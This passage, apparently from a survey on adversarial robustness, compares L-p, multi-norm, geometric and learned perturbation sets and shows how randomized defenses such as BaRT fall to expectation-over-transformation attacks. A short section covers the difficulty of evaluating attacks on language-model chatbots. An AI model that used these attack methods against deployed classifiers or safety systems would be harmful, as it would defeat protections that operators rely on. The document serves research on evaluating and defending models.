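| L-infinity, 16/255, and L2, about 18.8 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training at 4/255 tripled the mean score on attacks the network had not seen, so some robustness carries over. But going from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the L-infinity score and lowered the mean score on other attacks, so testing only with L-infinity attacks would lead to choosing the wrong network. L2 training gave better results, and adding L-infinity attacks to it improved the mean score by only 0.2 points.

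The strength of the test also matters. One network trained against L2 noise seemed robust to small warps but failed on larger ones.

A network can gain some robustness to these attacks without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised the mean score of one standard network from 13.2 to 23.2. This gain is smaller than L-p training provides, but AugMix also slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images.

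A model can have a good mean score and still fail against one attack, and an attacker will use whichever attack works. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but against the worst attack every model did worse than random guessing.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Auto-ART* (2026) finds the same gap between norms in ten models from RobustBench. Their robustness averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than under L-infinity attacks alone, and their robustness in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. L1 attacks consistently did the most damage to models trained against L-infinity attacks.

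Training against several norms at once has improved, but accuracy is still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses among them according to the input. Its union accuracy under L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks is 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet it reaches 39.65%, compared with 37.52% and 35.84%.

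Union accuracy also depends on all three budgets. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 for two sets of L-infinity, L2 and L1 budgets: (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12). The L-infinity budgets differ by a factor of four, so a figure for "multi-norm robustness" means little without the budgets.

The most favorable recent evidence comes from purification, which tries to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tuned a purifier only on L-infinity attacks. On CIFAR-10, it reports 65.11% accuracy under L1 attacks with a budget of 12 and 73.57% under L2 attacks with a budget of 1. If these numbers are accurate, much more robustness carries over than in the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained. But these are self-reported upper bounds on robust accuracy, and an attack designed for this purifier might lower them.

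*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) also finds that purification generalizes better to unfamiliar norms, whereas adversarial training generalizes better to new attacks in the same norm. Purification requires less knowledge of the attack, but it depends more on knowledge of the data. When a purifier's image generator had been trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped significantly on CIFAR-100.

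The 2018 conclusion therefore needs a small correction. Robustness inside an L-p ball carries over to other kinds of change on average, sometimes to a useful degree, but not reliably enough to withstand an attacker who can choose the kind of change.

The training method has generalized better than the trained networks. Adversarial training works against rotations, fog or warping when researchers include them in training, but researchers have to know in advance what to include. Goodfellow hoped for a solution that would generalize without that knowledge. It is too early to rule one out, since nobody has solved the toy problem.

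### The debate over certificates

Mangal and colleagues conclude that it is still worth proving robustness inside L-p balls. They concede that the threat model is too weak because real attackers don't stay inside the ball, and too strong because they often can't reach all of it. They still regard robustness inside the ball as a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses.

One of their reasons applies even without an attacker. A model that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture is relying on something that doesn't make an animal a dog. Similarly, if a meaningless change to a few pixel values alters a model's answer, the model must be relying on something irrelevant. They add that L-p robustness has improved other properties in various studies, such as how well people can interpret a model's predictions.

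They also argue that the techniques transfer to other perturbations. The rotated versions of an image, for example, don't form an L-p ball, but a researcher can describe each by its angle and bound the angle. They think measuring similarity with a second neural network doesn't allow a reliable proof, because an attacker might fool both networks at once.

Most importantly, a proof ends the contest between attackers and defenders inside the ball, because no new attack there can invalidate it. Mangal and colleagues state this guarantee as a theorem that assumes inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart and the correct label is the same throughout each ball.

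Leading methods for certifying a network after training could take five minutes per image, even on a small network. Mangal and colleagues therefore recommend training networks so that a fast method can certify them. A deployed system could then check every input and reject any it cannot certify.

The most serious objection is that the check can pass on a successful attack, because it only establishes that the model gives the same answer to all inputs near the one it received. Suppose an attacker draws a line across a 7, and the model classifies the result as a 4. If the model also answers "4" throughout the ball around the altered image, the check passes, and the system accepts a wrong answer with a valid certificate. The guarantee covers only attacks that move the original image by at most ε, so it doesn't cover attacks like the random lines that Gilmer and colleagues drew. The theorem's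 assumption about labels can also fail, since people read some digits differently after changes within the usual bound of 0.3.

This objection is decisive against L-p certificates as a security guarantee for images, but much weaker against the argument about techniques. If a few numbers, such as an angle or an amount of money, describe what an attacker can do, a proof based on norms can cover a realistic set of attacks.

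### Problems that have no natural ball

The lack of an agreed perturbation set has hindered robustness research on language models. Rando and colleagues argue that robustness has become harder to define, achieve and evaluate in this area. They presented a version of their paper at a leading machine learning conference in 2026 under the blunter title *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

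An image classifier should change its answer when somebody replaces the cat in a picture with a dog, so researchers have to limit how much an attacker can change the picture. A chatbot should never give harmful instructions, whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker use any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. But a harmful output doesn't show a weakness if the user asked the chatbot to repeat harmful text he had typed in himself, because he learns nothing new from it.

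Success is also harder to measure. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. A defense that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. People still find better attacks by hand than automatic searches do. Companies also update their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

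Rando and colleagues also report a more optimistic view, that the field has become messier because researchers now work on real security problems instead of toy ones. They accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly. For scientific understanding, however, they recommend studying precisely defined subproblems, as researchers did with L-p balls for images. They see little hope for progress on the vaguer problems if researchers can't make progress on these.

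This supports the argument from refutable claims, but it is not a reason to use an L-p ball for text. L-p research also shows that a precisely defined problem can stay unsolved for a decade.

### What a paper can conclude from a test problem

A paper that uses the L-p ball as a test problem should say so and not present its result as a security result. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers who can't describe a realistic attacker to give a different and more specific reason for studying small perturbations.

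A paper that uses an L-p ball as a test problem can conclude that its method has higher robust accuracy than earlier methods at the same norm and budget, if it attacks all of them equally hard. A customary budget is sensible because the purpose is to compare methods. The paper can also treat a failure inside the ball as a failure against real attackers, if it checks that they could submit the inputs that caused it.

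A paper that tests a model only within an L-p ball can't conclude that the model is secure, that it resists changes in other norms, or that it is more robust in general than a model with a lower score. To claim that robustness carries over, the paper needs a separate test with kinds of change that weren't used to develop the defense. It should test each kind at several strengths and report the worst result as well as the average.

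Even a test problem needs a budget that leaves the correct label unchanged, and the customary 8/255 on CIFAR-10 doesn't quite meet that condition.

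## Claims about random conditions: which variations the set must cover

The checklist item about "worst-case randomized defenses" can be read as requiring S(x) to contain every change that a random environment, such as a road in changing weather, can make to the input x, even if there is no attacker.

### What a million trials can show

A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the one-in-a-billion fault that Carlini and colleagues describe. If none of those trials fails, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion, at the same confidence level, would take about three billion trials without a failure.

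Such rare failures can matter. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second takes a billion in about 386 days of continuous driving. If one picture in a billion causes an error, a fleet of 10,000 cars will have an error about every 56 minutes.

Now suppose that somebody proves the model right on every member of S(x). Let x′ be the input that the model receives after random conditions have altered x. The model can only err if x′ lies outside S(x), so

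$$P(\text{error}) \;\le\; P\big(x' \notin S(x)\big).$$

To show that the failure rate is at most one in a billion, the tester needs a set of variations that leaves out at most one in a billion of the cases that occur. If a camera's tilt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree, a range of ±2 degrees leaves out 4.6% of cases. The range must be about ±6.1 degrees to leave out only one in a billion.

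When evaluators have an attack but no proof, Carlini and colleagues want them to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, whether or not security is the motive.

A recent example of a proof about random conditions comes from analog chips, which run a neural network directly in their circuits. Manufacturing variation makes each chip slightly different. Engineers usually simulate many random chips, which can take up to a day for a small image classifier. *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2026) instead calculates bounds on each layer's output over a whole range of manufacturing variation, which takes a few seconds on a home computer. The perturbation here is a change in the circuit rather than the input, but the same inequality applies. The method doesn't yet include electrical noise or mismatch between devices on the same chip,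 so it can't rule out failures they cause.

### Pixel noise outside the customary balls

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed random number to every color value. It is a simple model of the noise in a camera sensor. With a standard deviation σ of 0.1, its typical L2 norm on a CIFAR-10 image is

$$\|\delta\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5.$$

The norm hardly varies from one draw to the next, because it adds up 3,072 independent squares. It nearly always lies between 5.3 and 5.8. The largest change to any single value is typically a little under 0.4. (Both figures ignore clipping, which cuts off values below 0 or above 1 and makes the changes somewhat smaller.)

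So the noise is about eleven times too large for the usual L2 budget of 0.5 and twelve times too large for the L-infinity budget of 8/255. Roughly three quarters of the color values move by more than 8/255. A proof for either ball therefore covers almost none of the images that this noise produces. Typical noise fits in both balls only if σ is below about 0.0085, or two steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

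Enlarging the ball is a poor remedy. An L2 ball of radius 6 contains the noise, but it also contains perturbations that Sharif and colleagues used to mislead people, which random noise almost never does.

Gaussian noise also has no upper limit. Every possible change has some tiny probability, so a set of all possible outcomes would contain every image, and no model could pass a worst-case test on it. A claim about such noise therefore has to exclude a stated share of outcomes.

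### Rotations and shifts

Other variations do have natural limits, and a few numbers describe them. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by an angle θ and shift it by a distance in each direction. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the center, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\\delta v\end{pmatrix}.$$

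The rotations go up to 30 degrees in either direction and the shifts up to about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. These limits were chosen so that the altered images would still look like the originals and therefore keep their labels. A claim about a particular camera would require measuring how far that camera tilts.

Engstrom and colleagues tested 775 versions of each image, using a grid of 31 rotation angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The table gives the share of images classified correctly after one random change, the worst of ten random changes, and the worst change on the grid.

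| Dataset and training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Worst on grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, against L-infinity attacks | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, on random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The third row is a good argument for worst-case testing. For about a third of the images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered, some rotation and shift on the grid causes an error. Random testing would miss this problem, because the network does slightly better on randomly rotated and shifted images than on unaltered ones. Training on the worst of ten random changes for each image raised the grid accuracy to 69.2%.

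L-infinity training hardly helped on CIFAR-10 and made things worse on MNIST, where the grid reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 26.0% and the L-infinity-trained network's to 1.2%.

The usual attack, which follows the slope of the loss, does badly on this set. After 200 steps, it left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while ten random guesses reduced it to 20.1%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the attack gets stuck on a low peak. Evaluators who carry this method over from L-p balls will therefore overestimate robustness.

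The grid can miss errors too. Its angles are 2 degrees apart, and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. The angles that fool a network are often scattered over the range, so some may lie between grid points. The grid accuracies are still upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy over the full range.

The description of the set should also include how the empty corners of a rotated image are filled. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with black, although a real camera would show more of the scene. To check whether lost image content caused the errors, they placed the images on a larger black canvas, and the grid still reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 6.6% accuracy. But networks trained with black corners did significantly worse on corners filled with a mirror image, and vice versa.

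### Proofs for camera movements

Turning a camera can change an image in ways that rotating or shifting the finished photograph can't. If a car approaches a stop sign at an angle, for example, the near edge of the sign looks taller than the far edge. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, prove robustness to such changes for flat objects like signs and road markings. They argue that an L-p ball big enough to contain the resulting images would also contain so many others that a proof would usually fail.

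Their method starts from a standard formula that relates two views of the same flat surface:

$$H = K\Big(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\Big)K^{-1}$$

K describes the camera, including its focal length. R is its rotation and t its movement, while n and d give the direction of the surface and its distance. The matrix H maps each point in the first picture to its position in the second. The proof then takes three steps:

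1. Write each pixel's brightness as a function of the camera movement.
2. Enclose this function between upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces. A limit on how fast the brightness can change ensures that it doesn't cross them between the points the program has checked.
3. Give these bounds to a verification program, which tries to prove that the network's answer stays the same for every image between them.

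For an MNIST network, this certified 76% of the images for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for turns of up to 5 degrees and none for 10 degrees. For traffic sign networks, it certified nothing for turns of up to 5 degrees or movements of up to a meter, although 178 of the checks ran out of time. Durand and colleagues also tested a network that tells pilots whether a runway is visible. They certified only 16% of its test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree, both very small changes for an approaching aircraft.

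These percentages are lower bounds. They become less informative as the range of movement grows, because the straight-line bounds then include more images that no camera movement produces. The proofs also assume that nothing blocks the view of the surface, and the reported tests vary only one kind of movement at a time.

In aviation and driving, engineers can take the limits from the operational design domain, the list of conditions they designed the system for. Benchmark photographs have no such list. Durand and colleagues had to estimate even their focal length, so "5 degrees" on MNIST doesn't describe any real camera.

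Brightness is another quantity that researchers can specify directly. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) checked vehicle controllers against five requirements. The controllers met all five on unchanged images. With image changes such as varied brightness, one controller failed one requirement at both strengths tested.

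### Sets learned from examples

Nobody has a simple formula for fog or for the way light falls into a room, but people can photograph the same scene under different conditions. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use such pairs to train a generator g. It takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and produces an altered version of x. The perturbation set is then

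$$S(x)=\{\,g(z,x) : \|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

This is a ball again, but a ball of codes, and a small change in the code can mean thicker fog.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests for such a set, both on pairs the generator has not seen. For worst-case claims, the set should contain a close approximation of the real altered image. For claims about averages, a random member of the set should also resemble real alterations with reasonable probability. For 12 kinds of image corruption on CIFAR-10, including snow, fog and blur, the average error was 0.005 for the closest member and 0.029 for a random one.

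To choose ε, they encode the held-out pairs and take the smallest radius that includes all the codes. For CIFAR-10, they held out 1,000 images with 12 corruptions each, or 12,000 pairs. If these were independent draws from the real conditions, the next pair's code would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of falling outside the radius. Showing this way that the set misses only one case in a billion would take billions of pairs. Learning the set from data therefore has the same problem as random testing, while a limit from physics or engineering avoids it.

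Their robustness tests used smaller sets. The largest radius in the CIFAR-10 results, 10.2, is the 75th percentile of the codes, so about a quarter of the corrupted images had codes beyond it. Within that radius, accuracy was 10.1% for an ordinary network, 17.8% for a network trained on the corrupted images, and 55.6% for a network trained on the worst members of the learned set. The last network was also the most accurate on three kinds of corruption absent from training, at 89.9%, compared with 85.0% for the network trained on corrupted images.

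The results for lighting were more mixed. Wong and Kolter used photographs of a thousand scenes, each under 25 kinds of light, and trained networks to identify the material at every point. Worst-case training raised accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% under the worst lighting in the set, but lowered it from 45.2% to 41.7% under the recorded lighting.

A learned set may also contain images that no real condition produces. Training keeps the generator's average error small, but the error at a single point can still be very large. Wong and Kolter prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small, to avoid leaving out real threats. As with impossible records in tabular data, the extra images don't invalidate a proof, but when an attack finds an error, someone has to check that the image is realistic.

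Some verification benchmarks now use generators as well. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that represent the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verification program must prove that the estimate stays close to the true value. Another benchmark does much the same for a taxiing aircraft's position and heading. Such proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, so they don't cover a wet taxiway if the generator never produces one.

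Physical units alone don't make a limit realistic either. One benchmark in the same competition varies the electricity demand in a power grid, but its designers admit that the variation doesn't exactly match physical laws. They adjusted its size according to whether a simple attack could easily find an error.

### Average, worst-case and probabilistic robustness

A worst-case result treats an error that occurs under half of all conditions the same as one that occurs under a billionth of them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a measure that tolerates a stated failure probability ρ. It needs a probability distribution r over the allowed changes Δ. For an input x with the right answer y, let

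$$p(x,y)=P_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)\ne y\big]$$

be the probability that a random change makes the model err. The three error rates are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,p(x,y)\,\big]\\
\text{probabilistic:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x,y)>\rho\}\,\big]\\
\text{worst-case:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne y\text{ for some }\delta\in\Delta\}\,\big]
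\end{aligned}$$

where **1** stands for 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 0.5% of the changes to an image cause an error. The image then adds 0.005 to the average count and 1 to the worst-case count. With ρ at 1%, it adds nothing to the probabilistic count.

To train a network for this, Robey and colleagues draw random changes to each image and minimize the average loss over the worst share ρ of them. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with changes drawn uniformly from the L-infinity ball of radius 8/255:

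| Training | Unaltered | Random changes | Right for at least 99% of changes | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistic network is the best of the three if the changes are random, but it is almost useless against an attacker. Both can be true because the changes that fool it make up a tiny part of the ball.

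A linear classifier shows why the difference can be so large. Only the part of a change perpendicular to the decision boundary affects the prediction. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can put the whole change in that direction. For a random point from the same ball on CIFAR-10, the part in that direction has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√3072, or 0.009. This part exceeds 0.021 in 1% of cases and 0.054 in one case in a billion. An image 0.06 from the boundary is therefore safe from practically all random changes, but worst-case robustness requires a distance of more than 0.5.

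Robey and colleagues prove a related result for two normally distributed classes. As the number of dimensions grows, the accuracy lost by requiring probabilistic robustness shrinks to zero for any fixed ρ above zero, while the loss from requiring worst-case robustness does not.

### When worst-case analysis demands too much

A worst-case requirement over a ball is therefore excessive for random pixel noise. Meeting it can lower ordinary accuracy a lot, by about ten points in the table above, while preventing errors that noise would practically never cause. Carlini and colleagues also note that an error on a random input may have a different impact from an error on an input an attacker chose.

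The argument is much weaker for rotations, shifts and camera movements. A rotation and shift can be described by three numbers rather than 3,072 pixel values, so the harmful changes can fill a large part of the set. A single random rotation and shift made the ordinary CIFAR-10 network wrong on 39% of the images, which shows that harmful changes can easily occur by chance.

Probabilistic robustness also depends on knowing the distribution r. If some harmful conditions are up to k times as common in reality as in r, the failure probability can be up to kρ. A model whose tested ρ is 1% could fail up to 10% of the time in a region where snow is ten times as common as the testers assumed. A worst-case result depends only on the limits of the set, not on how often each condition in it occurs.

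Conditions can also persist from one picture to the next, as when a camera mount is bent. If a model errs at 1% of all possible tilts, every car may have trouble with one picture in a hundred, or one car in a hundred may have trouble with every picture. The probability of error is the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous for the people in the affected car.

A very small ρ is hard to verify by sampling. For a ρ of one in a billion, testers would have to try about three billion random changes on each image without finding an error. For errors that rare, they need a mathematical argument about either the worst case or the probability of an error.

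A claim can combine the two approaches. Suppose a camera can tilt by at most 6 degrees because of how it is mounted, and its sensor adds random noise. The tester can require that for every tilt t in this range, the noise causes an error with probability at most ρ:

$$\max_{|t|\le 6^\circ}\; P_{\text{noise}}\big[f(\text{rotate}_t(x)+\text{noise})\ne y\big]\;\le\;\rho.$$

This takes the worst case over the tilt, which has a firm limit and may persist from one picture to the next. It takes a probability over the noise, which has no limit and changes with every picture.

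## Defenses that use randomness: what the attacker sees and how often he may try

The checklist item about "worst-case randomized defenses" may also refer to randomness inside the defense. Such a defense draws random values r each time it runs, for example to rotate an image by a random angle before classifying it. Its output f(x, r) depends on both the input x and the random values r. The defender chooses the distribution of r, but not that of weather or sensor noise.

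S(x) is still the set of inputs the attacker may submit, but the same altered image may now fool the model on one draw of r and not on the next. A robustness claim must therefore also state what the attacker knows about r when he chooses his input and how many times he may try.

### Three probabilities of failure

Suppose the attacker must choose a change δ before the defense draws r. His best choice is the change most likely to cause an error:

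$$P_{\text{hidden}}=\max_{\delta}\;P_r\big[f(x+\delta,r)\ne y\big].$$

Here δ ranges over all changes that keep x + δ inside S(x). If the attacker sees r first, he can choose a different change for each draw, so he succeeds whenever the drawn version of the model has any weak point in S(x):

$$P_{\text{seen}}=P_r\big[f(x+\delta,r)\ne y\ \text{for some }\delta\big].$$

An attacker who can't see r may still submit the same input N times. If the defense draws new, independent values each time and a single error is enough for him, he succeeds with probability

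$$P_{N}=1-(1-P_{\text{hidden}})^N.$$

Suppose a defense picks one of two classifiers, A and B, with equal probability. Within S(x), A errs only on image a, and B errs only on a different image, b.

| Attacker | What he does | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits before the draw | Submits a or b | 1/2 |
| Sees the draw | Submits a if the defense drew A, and b if it drew B | 1 |
| Commits before the draw, five attempts | Submits a five times | 31/32 |

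P_hidden can't exceed P_seen, because an attacker who sees the draw can ignore it, but P_N can exceed both. If B had no weak point, P_hidden and P_seen would both be 1/2, but at least one of five attempts would succeed with probability 31/32, the chance that the defense picks A at least once.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Some require it to fool the model on all ten of ten random draws. An image that fools the model on 90% of draws passes this test only 35% of the time, but it is practically certain to fool the model at least once in ten draws.

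Many defenses take a majority vote over several draws, which changes P_hidden again. If an altered image causes an error on 40% of single draws, a vote over 101 draws is wrong about 2% of the time. If it causes an error on 60%, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time.

### What the defender can keep secret

A defense's secret must be easy to replace, like a cryptographic key, and Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random values that the defense draws anew for each input meet both conditions, since knowing the last draw doesn't help with the next one. But if the defense adds the same random vector to every output, an attacker who knows what an output should have been can recover the vector by subtracting that from the actual output.

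The distribution of the draws is also hard to keep secret. It is part of the defense's program, and replacing it may require retraining, because defenders often train the model on inputs altered in the same random way. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, add that an attacker who can only query a model may still work out which transformations it applies. He can then average over them on his own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the distribution.

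Hiding the random draws from the attacker often protects less than the defender expects. In 2018 the inventors of a defense that randomly drops and rebuilds parts of an image called the attacker's ignorance of the draws "particularly crucial". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reduced the accuracy of their strongest version to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget they had considered, with an attack that used only the distribution of the draws.

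### Expectation over transformation

Most attacks take small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient of a randomized defense changes with every draw, so a step that works against one draw may be useless against the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over m draws at each step:

$$x'\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\Big[x'+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla L\big(f(x',r_j),y\big)\Big)\Big]$$

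The step size is α, and Π returns the result to S(x) if the step leaves it. The attack takes new draws for the next step.

When used to evaluate a defense, EOT requires the attack to find one change that works across the whole distribution of random draws. It therefore estimates P_hidden, though, as with any attack, the estimate is only a lower bound. It doesn't estimate how often an attacker could succeed if he saw the draw.

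The inventors of another 2018 defense thought such an attack would be "computationally impossible". Their defense enlarges an ImageNet image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a 331-pixel canvas, which gives 12,528 possible versions. When the inventors attacked a small, fixed set of these versions, the model still classified 32.8% of the images correctly. EOT reduced this to 0% at an L-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255, even though an attack counted only if it succeeded on all ten random draws. The earlier attack had found changes that worked on its fixed set but not on other draws.

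An attacker doesn't have to try all 12,528 versions, because the precision of an average depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible versions. With 100 draws, the standard error of an estimated error rate is at most 5 percentage points. Carlini and colleagues therefore warn that an exponentially large space of random values may not make an attack exponentially harder. Images that fool the model on a moderate number of draws often fool it on new draws too.

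A single network classifies all 12,528 versions, and they show nearly the same picture, so one change can fool it on almost every draw. Having many versions would help if they had different weak points. If each version erred on a different image, P_hidden would be 1/12,528.

*Obfuscated Gradients* also tested stochastic activation pruning, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. The defense's inventors had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. A multi-step attack that averaged gradients over ten random draws reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. Under a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the network erred on all ten draws, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

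### The barrage of random transforms

BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a 2019 defense, uses far more randomness. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes it as selecting several image transformations at random, applying them in random order and randomizing their settings. The transformations come from ten groups, including JPEG compression, swirling, added noise and zooming. BaRT's inventors reported 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defenses.

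Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT because its inventors could not release the original. They attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so an attack has to approximate one.

| How the attack obtains gradients | Accuracy |
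|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Small neural networks imitate the transformations, as in BaRT's original evaluation | 52.3% |
| The attack treats each transformation as if it changed nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation elsewhere | 25.2% |

All three attacks average over random draws, so the differences between them come from the gradients. In the imitating networks, an output pixel depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, but cropping a 224-pixel image can move its content much further. The original evaluation used these poor gradients and so overestimated BaRT's robustness.

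Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest defense of this kind they could. They used only transformations with exact gradients and tuned the settings for robustness.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Imagenette, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their own attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

Their own attack also averages over draws, but it uses a different loss and a better method of choosing the steps. They attribute its success to gradients that vary less from draw to draw. So an evaluation needs at least EOT, but with EOT it can still be wrong by more than 60 points.

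The AutoAttack results support RobustBench's rule excluding defenses with random outputs. AutoAttack would have put the Imagenette defense's robust accuracy at 85.5%, when it is at most 6.3%. The exclusion shows only that a standard attack can't rank randomized defenses reliably, not that they are weak.

### When the protection comes from extra errors

Gao and colleagues attacked five randomized defenses that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, this time using only one random draw per step. By taking smaller steps or more of them, they still succeeded on 96% to 100% of the images. Against the resizing defense, they needed only 200 gradient calculations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. An attack that takes many small steps, each with a new draw, already averages over the randomness to some extent.

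Averaging over several random draws within each step becomes worthwhile when the defense is more random. Against strong Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

But more randomness causes more errors on unaltered images. Defenders therefore retrain the model on randomly transformed images until it gives the same answer on most draws. Gao and colleagues argue that this retraining removes the protection, and they prove it for a simple task. The input is a single number, normally distributed around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier answers with the sign of the input. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 to the input before classifying it, and retraining moves the threshold from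 0 to 1 to compensate.

Their formulas give the following results for a budget of 0.5 and random numbers with a standard deviation of 1:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| With random numbers | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| With random numbers, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
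| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of its correct answers that a classifier keeps under attack (the last column). The random numbers raise that share a little, until retraining and voting undo the gain. They don't improve robust accuracy as it is usually defined (the middle column). The defended classifier keeps a larger share only because it gives fewer correct answers before the attack.

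Their experiments on Imagenette at 8/255 used up to six of BaRT's transformations and a vote over 500 draws. Retraining raised accuracy on unaltered images above 90%, and the attack then succeeded nearly every time. They didn't test the full BaRT, which applies 25 transformations, because training it would have taken too much computation. Sitawarin and colleagues' results suggest that the full version wouldn't have done much better.

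Gao and colleagues see a use for random transformations against an attacker who can make only a few queries, because he can't average away the noise in the model's outputs.

### Repeated attempts and fixed draws

Randomness helps an attacker who can query the model many times and needs only one error. If a model classifies an altered image correctly with probability p on each independent draw, it is right on all of N attempts with probability pᴺ. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a deterministic version of the same defense, which makes one random draw in advance and uses it for every input, so its answer to a given image never changes. If p is 0.9 and the attacker submits the same image twenty times, the deterministic version has a 90% chance of being right every time, and the randomized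 one has a 12% chance.

Lucas and colleagues write the inequality pᴺ ≤ q for each input, where q is the deterministic version's chance of being right, but it holds only on average. For one image and one fixed draw, q is either 0 or 1. If the fixed draw gets the image wrong, q is 0, and the inequality fails whenever the randomized version is sometimes right.

The comparison also assumes that the attacker keeps submitting the same image. Suppose the defender in the earlier example picks A or B once and keeps the choice secret. An attacker who submits a and then b will succeed within two attempts. If the defender picks again before each attempt, the attacker succeeds within two attempts with probability 3/4. So a fixed draw is safer against an attacker who repeats the same input, but it can be worse against one who varies it.

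Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. For every size, including the usual 100 copies, the randomized version became less accurate as the number of attempts rose, and eventually less accurate than the deterministic version.

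Lucas and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on randomized and deterministic versions of three defenses. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote included five noisy copies of the image. The two versions were also nearly identical in robustness for a defense that adds noise to an image and then moves it toward images that are typical under the defense's model.

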